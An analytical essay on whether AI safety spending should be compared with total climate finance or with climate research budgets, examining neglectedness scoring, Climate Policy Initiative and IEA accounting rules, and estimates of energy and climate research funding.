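# Research budgets or total finance flows as the basis for comparing spending on climate change and AI risk

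## The spending comparison and the case for changing it

Donors and people choosing careers weigh climate change against severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), often by asking how much money each problem already receives. Climate finance, which is public or private money for cutting greenhouse gas emissions or adapting to climate change, totals roughly $2 trillion a year worldwide. AI safety spending, which is meant to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, is far smaller. People who want more work on AI risk cite the gap as evidence that the field is neglected.

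Critics of the comparison reply that most climate money goes to buying and building equipment such as solar farms, while most AI safety money pays for research. They argue that a fair comparison would compare only research spending. The dispute is over the basis of comparison, meaning which money to count on each side.

### Ranking problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness

The comparison comes out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of them rank global problems on three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. Tractability is how far extra effort would go towards solving it. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives. (Some writers prefer "importance" for scale and "solvability" for tractability, as Effective Altruism Concepts'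 *Three factor framework for focus area selection* notes.)

The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, devised the scheme. A careers-advice organisation then developed a numerical version, which it sets out in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. What a donor wants to know is how much good an extra dollar does, and three quantities multiply together to give the answer:

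- the good that comes from solving a given share of the problem (scale)
- the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve (tractability)
- the percentage increase that one extra dollar represents (neglectedness)

On this definition, neglectedness depends only on current spending. An extra $1 million increases spending in a $10 million field by 10% and in a $10 billion field by 0.01%.

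Early funding has an advantage because people tend to take the best opportunities first, leaving slightly worse ones for each further million. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mass immunisation of children, which is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it hard, so a new donor is less likely to find a top opportunity there. A field that few people have tried may also turn out to be easier than expected, and early work can reveal this.

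Low spending is only a clue, though, because a problem can be neglected for good reasons. Few institutes work on the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard. Narrowly defined problems also tend to score better than broad ones, so malaria looks more pressing than "global health", and 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it.

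On the 80,000 Hours scoring scale, each factor of ten in annual spending is worth two points. After adding up the scores for all the factors, 80,000 Hours treats a lead of four points as reasonable grounds for confidence that one problem ranks above another, and a lead of three or less as a close call. A definition of spending that counts only a hundredth of the money on one side therefore shifts the result by four points, which is enough to create or remove a clear lead.

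### The crude comparison in use

In the simplest version of the comparison, a writer answering a question on an effective altruist forum reported that Open Philanthropy had given $140 million to work on risks from advanced AI "over all time". The writer compared this with about $500 billion a year in climate-related financing, a figure credited to the journal *Nature*, and called the gap "around 10,000x". The writer suggested that even someone who thought climate change was a much more pressing problem might agree that AI safety was much more neglected.

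The division is wrong. $500 billion divided by $140 million is about 3,600, a little over a third of the stated gap.

The answer also compares a cumulative sum for AI grants with an annual figure for climate, which has the opposite effect of understating the gap. If the grants had been spread evenly over five years (a period chosen only for illustration), they would have come to $28 million a year, and the gap would be a factor of about 18,000. The claimed factor of 10,000 would be right if the grants had averaged $50 million a year. The AI figure also covers a single grant-maker, while the climate figure is a global estimate, so adding other AI funders would narrow the gap. None of these corrections comes close to reversing the answer's conclusion, because AI safety looks far more neglected than climate change whether the factor is 3,600 or 18,000.

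More importantly, the writer separated research from other spending in the $140 million AI total but not in the $500 billion climate total. The writer said that most of the AI money had gone to the AI company OpenAI, which had only a small safety team, and to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and that only a little had reached technical safety research.

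Others have reduced the climate figure for different reasons. A 2016 climate change profile by 80,000 Hours, quoted in Hare Robertson's *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile* (2019), put total resources at $100 billion to $1,000 billion a year. It then reduced this to an "effective" $10 billion to $100 billion because much of the spending would have happened anyway, did not address the extreme risks or was poorly allocated. This tenfold discount was for relevance and quality, regardless of whether the money paid for research. Hare Robertson thought the method unfair to problems whose solutions need a lot of capital. If the world has to spend several times what it does now, even a very large budget can be too small, and it would be better to compare current funding with the funding required.

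Another approach is to compare only philanthropic funding. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, which the organisation estimates is roughly 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. The one-year difference is minor compared with the fall in the ratio from thousands to 20.

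### Research, development, demonstration and deployment

In their reply, the critics sort money by the activity it pays for, and statisticians already have terms for this. The *Frascati Manual 2015*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is the standard reference for measuring research spending. It defines research and experimental development (R&D) as creative and systematic work that adds to the stock of knowledge or devises new applications of it. To qualify, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

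*Research* is the part of R&D that seeks new knowledge, with or without a practical use in view. *Development*, in full "experimental development", uses and adds to existing knowledge with the aim of creating new or better products and processes. In efficient lighting, to take a climate example, the OECD classes work on the materials in light-emitting diodes (LEDs) to make them cheaper and more efficient as applied research. It classes finding uses for the improved diodes and building them into consumer devices as experimental development.

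For AI, grants that Coefficient Giving describes offer plausible examples of both research and development. The nonprofit Redwood Research has done research by working out safety protocols meant to hold even if an AI model actively tries to subvert them. The start-up Theorem builds tools that help ensure AI-written code is correct by design, which counts as development as long as the work keeps producing new knowledge.

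*Demonstration* means building a first full-scale or near full-scale example to show that a technology works. The classic energy example is the first of a new line of nuclear power stations. Such a plant is hard to classify because it may consist almost entirely of existing technology and also sells electricity. The OECD rule counts only the extra cost of the plant's experimental nature as R&D. In a hypothetical case where the first reactor costs $6 billion and an ordinary one would have cost $5 billion, $1 billion is R&D. An AI equivalent might be a company's first trial of a new monitoring system across all the traffic of a deployed model, to find out whether the system catches misuse at that volume.

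Official statistics differ on which demonstration projects count as research. The OECD counts a demonstration that is an integral part of an R&D project, but not one that serves to inform policy or promote a product. The International Energy Agency, which has collected figures on government energy research since 1974, includes all kinds of demonstration projects, on the grounds that their outcomes may be uncertain and the risk is often too large for private firms to bear alone. It asks countries to list these projects separately where they can. A "research" figure for energy is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which convention it follows.

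*Deployment* means installing, buying or running a solution that already exists. The IEA's definition refers to commercially available products in normal operation, and the agency excludes deployment from its research figures. Examples include a household installing LED bulbs and an AI company running an established misuse filter on a public chatbot.

Work on a single AI tool can include both R&D and activities that don't count as R&D. Percy Liang at Stanford University created Cybench, a test of a model's cybersecurity risks, with support from Coefficient Giving. Creating it was development, but running it on each new model before release looks more like routine testing, which the OECD excludes from R&D even when research staff do it.

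Some spending fits none of the four terms. The OECD rules exclude policy advice, vocational training and the administration of research grants from R&D, and these activities are not deployment either. Such spending may be negligible in a field that spends trillions, but it could be a large share of the total in a small field.

### The argument for comparing research with research

The central observation in the critics' reply appears in an exchange about climate change alone. *A Case for Climate Change as a Top Funding Priority*, a forum post, conceded that annual spending of around $640 billion made the problem hard to call neglected, and complained that technical solutions dominated the spending. Adam Jermyn, who has worked on interpretability at the AI company Anthropic, replied that most of the money goes to deploying existing technologies rather than developing new ones, and that the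 development of carbon capture, for example, receives a tiny fraction. He guessed that climate change is more neglected than the $640 billion suggests if the question is which technologies would be most valuable to develop.

That is a modest claim, with a condition attached, and it does not mention AI. Turning it into an objection to the comparison with AI safety takes three premises and a conclusion:

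1. Climate finance totals consist mostly of deployment money.
2. AI safety spending is almost entirely research.
3. A fair comparison counts the same kind of activity on both sides.
4. So anyone comparing the two fields should compare research with research.

**Climate totals are mostly deployment.** Establishing this requires a breakdown of the total by activity. A breakdown by sector or type of investor isn't enough, because a dollar listed under "energy" could have paid for a laboratory or a wind farm. The argument also needs research to be a *small* share of the total, not just less than half. If deployment took 60% of $2 trillion and research took the rest, the total would be mostly deployment, but research would still come to $800 billion and changing the basis would barely narrow the gap. If research took 2%, the climate figure would shrink fifty-fold. The total must also include research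 money, since otherwise subtracting deployment leaves a remainder that isn't research spending.

**AI safety spending is almost entirely research.** Coefficient Giving's listed grants fund laboratory-style research, but also public datasets, policy work by think tanks, career transitions, and courses that have trained more than 4,500 people. Under the OECD rules, a study that gives decision-makers a thorough knowledge of some phenomenon can count as research, but close support for a particular policy cannot. The premise therefore holds only if the work that fails such tests is a small part of the spending, or if "research" is defined loosely enough to include it. A critic who uses the looser definition has to apply it to climate as well, and so count climate policy work and training. The premise also depends on whether AI safety spending includes safeguards, the measures that companies run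 on AI systems in use to prevent harm. If it does, safeguards must cost little compared with the research.

**A fair comparison counts the same kind of activity.** This is a claim about fairness, so spending data can't settle it. A fixed rule would be useful because, as *Everything is neglected* points out, almost every cause can be compared with a better-funded one, so people who choose their comparison freely can make nearly anything look underfunded. But a rule could match the type of funder instead, as comparing philanthropy with philanthropy does. To prefer matching by activity, one has to believe that research plays a similar part in solving both problems. If progress on AI risk depends mainly on finding something out, and progress on climate depends mainly on installing things, then research budgets cover most of the work on AI risk but little of the work on climate. One also has to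 believe that deployment spending doesn't produce the kind of progress expected from research, for instance by making a technology cheaper as factories produce more of it.

The three premises don't quite establish that research should be compared with research, because one could also match the two sides by including deployment spending on the AI side. The critic therefore has to show either that there is little such spending or that research is the activity a donor is deciding about. Jermyn's condition is of the second kind, since it restricts the question to what is worth developing.

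The restriction must then apply to the other two factors as well. Scale and neglectedness must describe the same problem, as 80,000 Hours insists, or the result means nothing. Someone who counts only spending on climate research should count only the climate harm that research could prevent. Comparing the research budget with the whole harm of climate change would make a dollar of climate research look better than it is, and the same is true of AI.

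## What climate finance totals count and leave out

The $2 trillion figure comes from the Climate Policy Initiative (CPI), an analysis and advisory organisation that has published estimates of global climate finance since 2011. Its *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes et al., 2026) puts the total at $2.008 trillion for 2024 and a preliminary $2.06 trillion for 2025.

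CPI deliberately leaves research and development out of this total, which is almost all deployment. The critics' reply is therefore wrong to assume that the total mixes a little research with a lot of deployment, and subtracting the deployment would not give the climate research budget.

### Who pays for what

Three sectors received 90% of climate finance in 2024: energy systems ($954 billion), transport ($497 billion), and buildings and infrastructure ($364 billion). The remaining 10% went to water, industry, farming, forestry, waste and projects that span several sectors.

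Two products account for almost half of the total. Solar panels took $567 billion, and battery-electric vehicles took nearly 80% of the transport money, or just under $400 billion. Adaptation to climate change received only $64 billion, plus a share of $36 billion for projects that also cut emissions. (These figures are less exact than they look: on its website, Climate Policy Initiative also gives $69 billion for adaptation in the same year.)

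Private sources provided most of the money. Banks and other commercial lenders provided $572 billion, households $333 billion and corporations $327 billion. Governments paid $140 billion directly from their budgets, about 7% of the total. Development banks, state-owned banks and state-owned companies provided most of the other public money.

Very little climate finance comes as grants, which came to $134 billion, compared with about $1,055 billion in loans and about $813 billion in equity. CPI counts any household purchase made without a loan as equity, so a family that buys an electric car with savings appears as an equity investor. Some of the grants also pay for hardware. For example, CPI treats public charging points for electric vehicles as government grants.

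### Commitments and loans at face value

Climate Policy Initiative (CPI) counts money in the year someone commits it, under rules set out in its methodology document *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025), which it also followed for the 2026 edition. A commitment is a firm obligation, such as a signed financing contract or a board's decision to fund an investment programme. If a company signs a $300 million contract in 2024 and pays it in three equal yearly instalments, CPI counts the whole $300 million in 2024. The amount actually spent may differ, because the project may later run over budget, shrink or collapse. CPI accepts that counting actual payments would give a more accurate picture of any one year, but it cannot get consistent payment data from so many sources.

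Climate finance totals include loans at face value, even when the borrower gets easy terms. Climate Policy Initiative's slide presentation *The Methodology behind the Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025) describes a low-cost loan of $60 million from the Export-Import Bank of Korea for sewers in the Cambodian town of Ta Khmau. CPI counts all $60 million, although Cambodia must repay it.

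Another method counts only the "grant element", the part of a cheap loan that amounts to a gift. A loan needs a grant element of at least 25% to qualify as official aid. If the Cambodian loan only just met that threshold, its grant element would be worth $15 million, a quarter of what CPI records.

CPI leaves out guarantees, because a guarantor may never have to pay anything. It also leaves out sales of existing assets, because selling a wind farm doesn't increase the number of wind farms.

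The $2 trillion therefore measures how much capital people commit to climate projects in a year. It is a poor measure of how much they give up, because many of them expect to get their money back with a profit.

### Why CPI excludes research and subsidies

CPI excludes three kinds of spending to avoid counting the same money twice:

- research and development of new technologies
- investment in factories that make clean products
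- feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price for clean electricity, and other subsidies whose main purpose is to repay an investment

The Climate Policy Initiative (CPI) counts the price of solar panels when somebody installs them. It leaves out the manufacturer's spending on its laboratory and factory, because the manufacturer has to recover that spending from the price of the panels, and including it would count part of the price twice. CPI also leaves out feed-in tariffs, because they repay investors for construction it has already counted.

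The double-counting argument works well for private research that leads to a successful product, but badly for public research, because a university doesn't recover its government grants from people who buy solar panels. It also fails for a start-up that spends $50 million on a new battery and goes bankrupt before selling any. Climate Policy Initiative's wording reflects part of this problem, because it excludes research and development in general in one passage but makes the double-counting argument only about *private* research in another. Most public research is missing from the total and isn't counted indirectly through product prices either.

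The price of a solar panel installed in 2024 helps pay for research done years earlier, and research done in 2024 will affect prices only once the resulting product goes on sale. So even the research cost included in the 2024 total is a poor guide to how much research was done that year.

CPI also leaves out most funding for start-ups, because it tracks money that goes directly into projects and physical assets. The total in its 2024 edition excludes about $6.3 billion a year of venture investment that CPI identified as relevant to adaptation.

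CPI's total may still include some research despite the exclusions. CPI has a category for work that spans several sectors, and "research and innovation initiatives" can qualify for it, alongside policy development, technical assistance and conservation. The whole category came to $86 billion in 2024, or 4% of the total, and certainly not all of it paid for research. CPI also relies on donors and development banks to label their own projects and doesn't audit every label, so some research could be counted under other headings. CPI's methodology has no separate rule for demonstration projects, so a first-of-its-kind plant that sells electricity could well be counted as an ordinary power station.

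The total also includes some subsidies. In the United States, an investor can put cash into a solar farm in exchange for the farm's tax benefits. CPI counts that cash as part of the farm's capital, so the tax break enters the total as private investment.

The critics therefore have to get their figure for research spending from separate statistics. People who cite the $2 trillion as the world's whole effort on climate change are leaving out public research, which would add to it.

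### One solar farm, from laboratory to tariff

In the same slide presentation, Climate Policy Initiative shows how it records a real solar project. A company financed the second phase of a 466.7-megawatt solar plant in India, and CPI recorded $87 million of private, domestic, corporate equity. If a bank had lent money for the plant, CPI would have recorded the loan separately as debt.

Climate finance totals include only that entry from a much longer chain of payments. The table shows the chain for a farm that costs $100 million to build. All the figures are invented, and the sums for research and the factory are this farm's share of those costs.

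| Step | Sum | Does CPI count it? |
|---|---|---|
| A university improves the solar cell with a public grant | $1 million | No |
| A manufacturer develops the cell for mass production | $2 million | Only as part of the panel price |
| The manufacturer builds a factory | $5 million | Only as part of the panel price |
| A developer buys the panels and builds the farm, using $30 million of its own money and a $70 million loan | $100 million | Yes, in full |
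| A pension fund buys the finished farm | $110 million | No, because it is a resale |
| Electricity customers pay $3 million a year above the market price for 20 years, through a feed-in tariff | $60 million | No, because it repays the investment |

Adding up every row gives $278 million for a farm that cost $100 million to build. CPI's rule gives $100 million, which is a sensible measure of how much capital went into the farm. The university's $1 million is the only cost of creating the farm that the rule leaves out entirely.

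However, the rule does not show who ultimately pays. CPI would record the whole $100 million as private money from the developer and the bank, even though electricity customers pay $60 million above the market price, without which the developer might never have built the farm. CPI's finding that about 62% of climate finance is private therefore reflects who first provided the money. Measuring how much the public contributed through deployment subsidies requires separate data.

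### One electric car, at full and incremental cost

CPI cannot track individual car sales, so it multiplies the number of electric cars sold in each country by their average price there. It counts only battery-electric cars, not plug-in hybrids, whose emissions depend on how people drive them.

Suppose an electric car costs $35,000 and a similar petrol car costs $30,000. The Climate Policy Initiative (CPI) counts the full $35,000, not just the $5,000 difference. If the buyer borrows $20,000, CPI assigns that amount to the lender and the other $15,000 to the household. (In practice, it estimates this split by applying typical loan sizes to all the sales in a market.) This is partly why households' own spending made up only $111 billion of the almost $400 billion total for electric vehicles in 2024. Loans and company purchases make up much of the rest.

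Under the rules in *Tracking energy investment*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) counts only the incremental cost of cleaner equipment, which is how much more it costs than the ordinary alternative. For the same car, the IEA would count $5,000, a seventh of CPI's figure.

The two rules differ more as clean technology gets cheaper. If the price of the electric car falls to $28,000, which is $2,000 less than the petrol car, CPI counts the full $28,000. The IEA counts zero rather than a saving of $2,000, because it ignores cases where the cleaner option costs less. If everyone switched to electric cars that were cheaper than petrol ones, CPI would report enormous investment and the IEA would report none.

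| | CPI counts | IEA counts |
|---|---|---|
| Electric car at $35,000, petrol car at $30,000 | $35,000 | $5,000 |
| Electric car at $28,000, petrol car at $30,000 | $28,000 | $0 |

Which rule is better depends on the question. A carmaker or a bank can use the full cost to see how much money the market for electric cars needs. The incremental cost is a better measure of how much the world spends *because of* climate change, since most people who buy electric cars would have bought a car anyway.

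CPI counts the full price of an electric car, but for a new building it counts only the extra cost of saving energy. One of its methods multiplies the value of a certified green building by the percentage that certification adds to the cost, then by the share of that extra cost that relates to energy. A $10 million office with a 5% green premium, 40% of which relates to energy, would add $200,000 to the total, or 2% of its value. Refurbishments that cut energy use are counted at full cost.

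The choice has a large effect on the headline. If the premium on every electric vehicle were a seventh of its price, as in the first example, counting only the premium would cut CPI's total by about $340 billion, or 17%. Solar power might shrink even more. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that large solar farms produced electricity 41% more cheaply in 2024 than the cheapest fossil-fuel alternative. Over the life of a typical farm, then, there may be no extra cost to count, and much of the $567 billion for solar would disappear under a strict incremental rule. (The IEA doesn't go this far. It uses incremental cost for cars, heating and appliances, but counts power stations in full.)

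### Why CPI and the IEA get almost the same total

Despite these differences, the two organisations' totals for 2024 are only about 1% apart once the IEA's fossil-fuel investment is excluded. CPI reports $2,008 billion and the IEA reports $2,031 billion. CPI's own comparison of the two shows that this match is mostly a coincidence, so it doesn't strongly confirm the $2 trillion figure.

| 2024, in billions of dollars | CPI | IEA |
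|---|---|---|
| Renewable power | 899 | 760 |
| Nuclear and other clean power | 0 | 72 |
| Energy storage | 51 | 57 |
| Low-emission fuels | under renewable power | 20 |
| Electricity grids | 1 | 388 |
| Efficiency and other energy use in buildings and industry | 386 | 418 |
| Transport | 492 | 312 |
| Adaptation, and projects with both benefits | 100 | 0 |
| Land use, waste and other emission cuts | 76 | 0 |
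| **Total without fossil fuels** | **2,008** | **2,031** |

(The rows fall a few billion short of the totals because of rounding and small items. CPI's transport figure here is $492 billion instead of $497 billion because it covers only cuts in emissions.)

CPI's figures are higher than the IEA's on some rows, by a combined $495 billion, and lower on others, by a combined $517 billion. These differences add up to about $1 trillion, half the size of either total, but happen to nearly cancel out.

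Grids account for the biggest difference between the totals from the Climate Policy Initiative (CPI) and the International Energy Agency (IEA). CPI counts a power line only if it connects exclusively to renewable energy, because most lines also carry electricity from fossil fuels. The IEA counts grid investment in general. CPI leaves out nuclear power because of what it calls "ongoing debates regarding risks and benefits". The IEA leaves out flood defences and forests because it studies energy.

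The $180 billion gap in transport reflects differences in coverage as well as the difference between full and incremental cost. CPI includes the full cost of railways, public transport and waterways. The IEA includes plug-in hybrids and more efficient petrol cars, which CPI excludes. Some of these coverage differences widen the gap and others narrow it, so the cost rule alone could account for less or more than $180 billion.

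CPI's and the IEA's figures for renewable power differ partly because of timing. CPI counts all of a project's investment in the year it is committed, while the IEA spreads the spending from the final investment decision to the year the plant starts running.

The CPI and IEA estimates are also not independent. CPI lacks good project data on energy efficiency in buildings and industry, so it starts with the IEA's global figures and breaks them down by country and type of investor. The two estimates therefore agree on energy efficiency partly because both use IEA figures.

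CPI's total of $2.008 trillion leaves out its provisional estimates of $121 billion for climate-related grid investment, $102 billion for metro systems and $17 billion to $25 billion for households' spending on adaptation. Including them would raise the total to about $2.25 trillion. CPI also revises old figures when its data improve. In the 2026 edition it raised its estimate for 2019 from $900 billion to $1,000 billion and lowered the one for 2023 from $1,903 billion to $1,891 billion. The total is therefore better read as roughly $2 trillion, since its third and fourth digits mean very little.

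The IEA's investment totals also exclude research and development, running costs, financing costs and company takeovers, which it analyses separately, so they can't be used as a research figure. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) puts expected energy investment for 2026 at $3.4 trillion, including coal, oil and gas. Fossil fuels made up $1.2 trillion of the equivalent total in 2024, so the $3.4 trillion is not a measure of climate spending.

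### Aid and government budgets

Other climate totals can include research, because they admit any project that aims to reduce climate change or its effects.

Aid is the clearest case. Donor governments report projects to an OECD database and mark whether climate change is a "principal" or "significant" objective. The OECD's definition of adaptation aid covers activities from "information and knowledge generation" to planning and putting measures in place, so both a study of which crops survive drought and an irrigation system could qualify. CPI uses this database, so some research could enter its total this way.

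The labels also leave open how much of a project to count. A road project might cost $50 million and include better drainage to cope with heavier rain. Counting all $50 million as climate aid would overstate the climate spending, so many users of the data count only a percentage of such projects. Ferdi's *methodology database on international public finance for climate change*, published by the French development research foundation, gives an example in which an adaptation commitment of 50 is multiplied by 64% and counted as 32. CPI applies a different percentage for each donor country, but only to projects where climate is a "significant" objective. Two totals for climate aid can therefore differ by a third or more even when they cover the same projects.

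National budgets and the European Union's climate spending share can also hide the split between research and deployment, on a larger scale. The EU set aside 37% of its €750 billion recovery fund, NextGenerationEU, for climate spending, or about €278 billion. A battery laboratory and a new railway could both count towards that share if the fund's rules class them as climate spending. The figure also covers several years of planned spending, so it needs adjustment before it is compared with an annual total.

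Adding government budgets to CPI's figure would not give a correct world total, because some of the money would be counted twice. The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, for example, promised about $370 billion for clean energy. Where that money repays people for building solar farms, CPI already counts the farms. But CPI also names governments' domestic spending as one of the main gaps in its data, so its $140 billion for governments is probably too low. Combining the two sources would require going through each budget line by line to separate research from deployment and remove whatever CPI has already counted.

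### Support for developing countries

In international negotiations, "climate finance" often means only the money that rich countries provide or raise for poorer ones. The OECD put this at $136.7 billion in 2024, up from $132.8 billion in 2023. The figure covers public money, plus the limited amount of private investment that it helped to attract. It is about a fifteenth of CPI's total, mainly because 85% of the money that CPI tracks stays in the country it comes from.

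The government of India objects to how people use CPI's number. In 2024 countries agreed on a goal of $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, with rich countries taking the lead, and called for $1.3 trillion a year from all sources. Readers who see CPI's total of $2 trillion could conclude that the world has already passed both. India's *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance*, a submission to the United Nations climate body's finance committee, points out that the total includes $731 billion that China raised and spent at home.

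India calculates from CPI's data that only $58.7 billion went from advanced economies to emerging and developing ones as grants or on easier terms than the market offers, made up of $26.4 billion in cheap loans, $24.8 billion in grants and $7.5 billion in equity. India has an interest in a low number because it negotiates for rich countries to pay more. Its arithmetic is still correct, and its complaint that CPI records promises instead of payments is fair.

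Three figures for "climate finance" in 2024 are in use, and the largest is 34 times the smallest. The two smaller ones are poorly suited to a comparison with AI safety spending because they leave out almost everything that rich countries spend on cutting their own emissions, whereas AI safety spending is counted wherever it takes place. The largest figure, $2 trillion, is the better choice for a global total, with a note that it includes the full price of millions of family cars.

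## What counts as climate research

The $2 trillion of climate finance leaves out research, and nobody publishes a single figure for the world's spending on climate research. The closest statistics cover energy research, which includes oil and gas but excludes drought-resistant crops and most climate science. A climate figure derived from them can be $1.5 billion or $215 billion a year, depending on what is counted.

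### Estimates of energy research

The IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) gives three worldwide estimates:

- about $55 billion of public spending on energy research in 2025
- about $160 billion of company spending on energy research in 2024
- $27 billion of venture capital for energy start-ups in 2025

These amounts total $242 billion, but the IEA advises caution about adding them, partly because public money and venture capital fund riskier work than companies do. Most company research fixes problems with existing products or improves them slightly.

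Venture capital, the money investors pay for a share of a young company, is only partly research spending. A new start-up may spend much of it on experiments, but later, larger rounds pay for demonstration plants and first factories. The $27 billion includes both kinds of spending.

The company figure depends on some large assumptions. The IEA starts from the accounts of more than 3,000 companies, most of them listed on stock exchanges. Those accounts don't divide research spending by technology, so the agency has to estimate the energy share. Based on interviews and patent filings, it assumes that two-fifths of carmakers' research spending goes to energy. That comes to $85 billion, more than half of all company energy research. An error of ten percentage points in that share would change the figure by about $21 billion, more than a third of the world's public energy research. The estimate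 also misses most unlisted companies, which makes it too low.

People who look up the public figure may find $26.8 billion instead of $55 billion. The lower figure is the 2024 total for the IEA's member countries, according to GreentechLead's *IEA highlights steady growth in global public investment in clean energy innovation* (2025). The IEA has 32 members, which do not include China, India or Brazil. China alone spends about as much public money as Europe, which spent $19 billion in 2024. The gap was similar in 2022, for which the IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets Data Explorer* (2023) gives $24.6 billion for members and $43.6 billion for the world.

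The members' true share is probably more than half. The IEA recently added European Union money that it had missed, which raised the EU budget's contribution for 2023 from $2.9 billion to $9.2 billion. The $26.8 billion seems to predate this change, because GreentechLead ranks the EU behind France for 2023, while the EU's contribution in the revised data is more than three times France's $2.6 billion. Both the members' total and the world total rely on estimates for the United States, which has not submitted official figures for any year since 2015.

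### Which research to include

Counting only low-carbon energy reduces the $55 billion to about $43 billion, based on the IEA's estimate that 78% of public spending in 2024 went to low-emissions technologies. The IEA's definition covers nuclear power, electricity grids and energy efficiency as well as renewables. It also includes spending that the agency can't assign to any technology, and a large share of China's funding is hard to assign. The $43 billion is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

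To match CPI's $2 trillion, which leaves out nuclear power, the research figure should leave it out too. Nuclear receives about 20% of public energy research funding in member countries. If the share were the same worldwide, excluding it would remove another $11 billion and leave about $32 billion.

Demonstration plants are harder to remove because the IEA includes them wherever governments report them. *Global energy innovation landscape at a pivotal moment*, a summary of the IEA's 2025 report by the combustion research body IFRF, puts public and private money set aside for large energy demonstrations this decade at around $60 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, that is $6 billion a year, so removing demonstrations might lower the public research total by about a tenth.

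In a single year the effect can be much larger. EU energy research funding fell from $9.2 billion in 2023 to $5.3 billion in 2024, mainly because the EU had awarded so much to demonstration projects in 2023. Some of the EU money that the IEA now counts will pay for factories making early commercial products, or for hydrogen that companies have yet to produce. The IEA classes this as research and demonstration but acknowledges that it differs from the usual grants for experiments. Under a stricter definition, some of it would count as deployment.

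The classification of state-owned companies matters most for China. The IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets* database covers the budgets of both central governments and state-owned companies, and these companies provide a significant share of China's public total. If they provided half of it (an invented share), reclassifying them as ordinary companies would move about $10 billion from public research to company research. The combined total would stay the same unless the IEA has already counted some of these companies in both categories, which it says is possible. If it has, the combined total is too high.

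Governments also support new energy technology with cheap loans, guarantees, tax breaks and promises to buy the product. The IEA says this support comes to billions of dollars a year but leaves it out of the public research figure, which mostly covers grants. Including it would raise that figure, though some of the money supports first commercial plants rather than research.

Counting research outside energy would also raise the total. Energy statistics don't cover work on reducing methane from cattle or helping cities cope with heat, and they cover only part of the research on cleaner industry. The missing part may be large. In *Science for whom?*, Sovacool, Daniels and AbdulRafiu (2022) studied 1,000 publicly funded projects on climate and energy and found that adaptation received more money than any other area, including energy systems. The sample isn't representative, so it can't be used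 to estimate how many billions to add to the world total.

Climate science studies the problem more than its solutions. *Climate Change* (2018), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reports that the proposed US federal budget for 2017 included $9.0 billion for clean energy technology and $2.8 billion for climate science. If the ratio were the same worldwide, climate science would add about $13 billion to the $43 billion for low-carbon energy. The actual figure is probably smaller, because few countries pay for as many climate satellites as the United States does.

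Whether the climate figure should include climate science depends on what the AI figure includes. If testing AI models for dangerous capabilities counts as AI safety research, satellites that measure how fast polar ice is melting should count as climate research.

### Research done for other reasons

Much clean energy research would go ahead even if nobody worried about the climate. In an IEA survey, 80% of energy experts and practitioners put energy security among the top three drivers of energy innovation in 2025, ahead of affordability, greenhouse gas emissions and national economic performance. Governments in IEA member countries spent about 0.1% of their national income on energy research in 1980, roughly twice today's share, because the oil crisis had made them worry about supply.

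The GAO tried to measure how much US federal climate spending had climate as its main purpose. It examined six agencies, which accounted for $11.4 billion of the $13.2 billion in climate funding proposed for 2017. Its staff read the programme descriptions in each agency's budget documents for Congress, looking for terms such as "climate change", "renewable energy" and "adaptation". They then sorted the 533 programmes into those focused mainly on climate change and those with several goals.

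Only 18 programmes had climate change as their main focus. They accounted for $632 million of the proposed 2017 funding, or about 6% of the six agencies' climate total. Seventeen were climate science programmes, such as a $112 million satellite project to measure polar ice. The other was a small clean-technology programme at the Department of Energy, which received $4.9 million in 2014 and nothing after that, so by this test the six agencies proposed no 2017 spending on clean energy research done mainly for the climate.

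The GAO found that 331 of the other 515 programmes focused on clean energy technology primarily for purposes such as cutting energy costs, reducing dependence on foreign fuel, creating economic growth or improving air quality. Another 137 did scientific research that also served purposes such as weather forecasting.

The 6% is probably too low as a measure of how much the government cared about climate change. The GAO relied on what agencies told Congress, and an agency that wants money for solar research may have political reasons to talk about jobs and energy security instead of climate change. The test is also all-or-nothing, so a programme that exists half for the climate and half for energy security counts as zero. The National Science Foundation had no qualifying programmes, partly because it funds research through broad programmes. The review can't be extended to agencies outside the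 six or to other countries.

There is no newer official US figure. The GAO based its review on climate funding reports from the White House budget office. In January 2026, GAO noted that the office had not sent Congress another report since the review came out.

The funders' motive hardly matters to someone who wants to know how much work is already going into better batteries. Public money paid for research on lithium-ion batteries in the 1970s, and the British government funded the first patent in 1981, decades before electric cars became a major climate measure. The batteries cut emissions today regardless of why that research was funded.

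But motive does affect which technologies get funded. The IEA lists floating plants for liquefying natural gas among the successes of public energy research. European governments paid for the early designs and tests in the late 1990s, and the agency expects such plants to provide more than an eighth of the world's liquefied gas capacity by 2030. Research meant to make energy cheap or secure can as easily increase fossil fuel production as improve batteries. This is a good reason to count energy research by technology and leave out fossil fuels, even for people who don't care about motives.

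People usually define AI safety spending by its purpose. Comparing it with spending on all low-carbon energy research, whatever the motive, would count incidental benefits only for climate and make AI safety look more neglected than it is. A fair comparison would either count only research intended to address climate change, or also count AI research that reduces severe risks as a side effect.

### Counting grants that mention climate

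Another way to find climate research is to search for it by name. For *The misallocation of climate research funding* (2020), Overland and Sovacool searched a database of 4.3 million research grants on all subjects. The grants were worth $1.3 trillion and came from 333 funders in 37 countries.

A narrow search of grant titles and summaries used nine terms, such as "climate change" and "greenhouse gas". A broad search used 89, including "heat pump", "electric vehicle" and "photovoltaic". A grant for better solar cells that never mentions the climate would appear only in the broad search. The narrow search therefore comes closer to finding research with a stated climate purpose, and the broad one to finding research on climate-related subjects.

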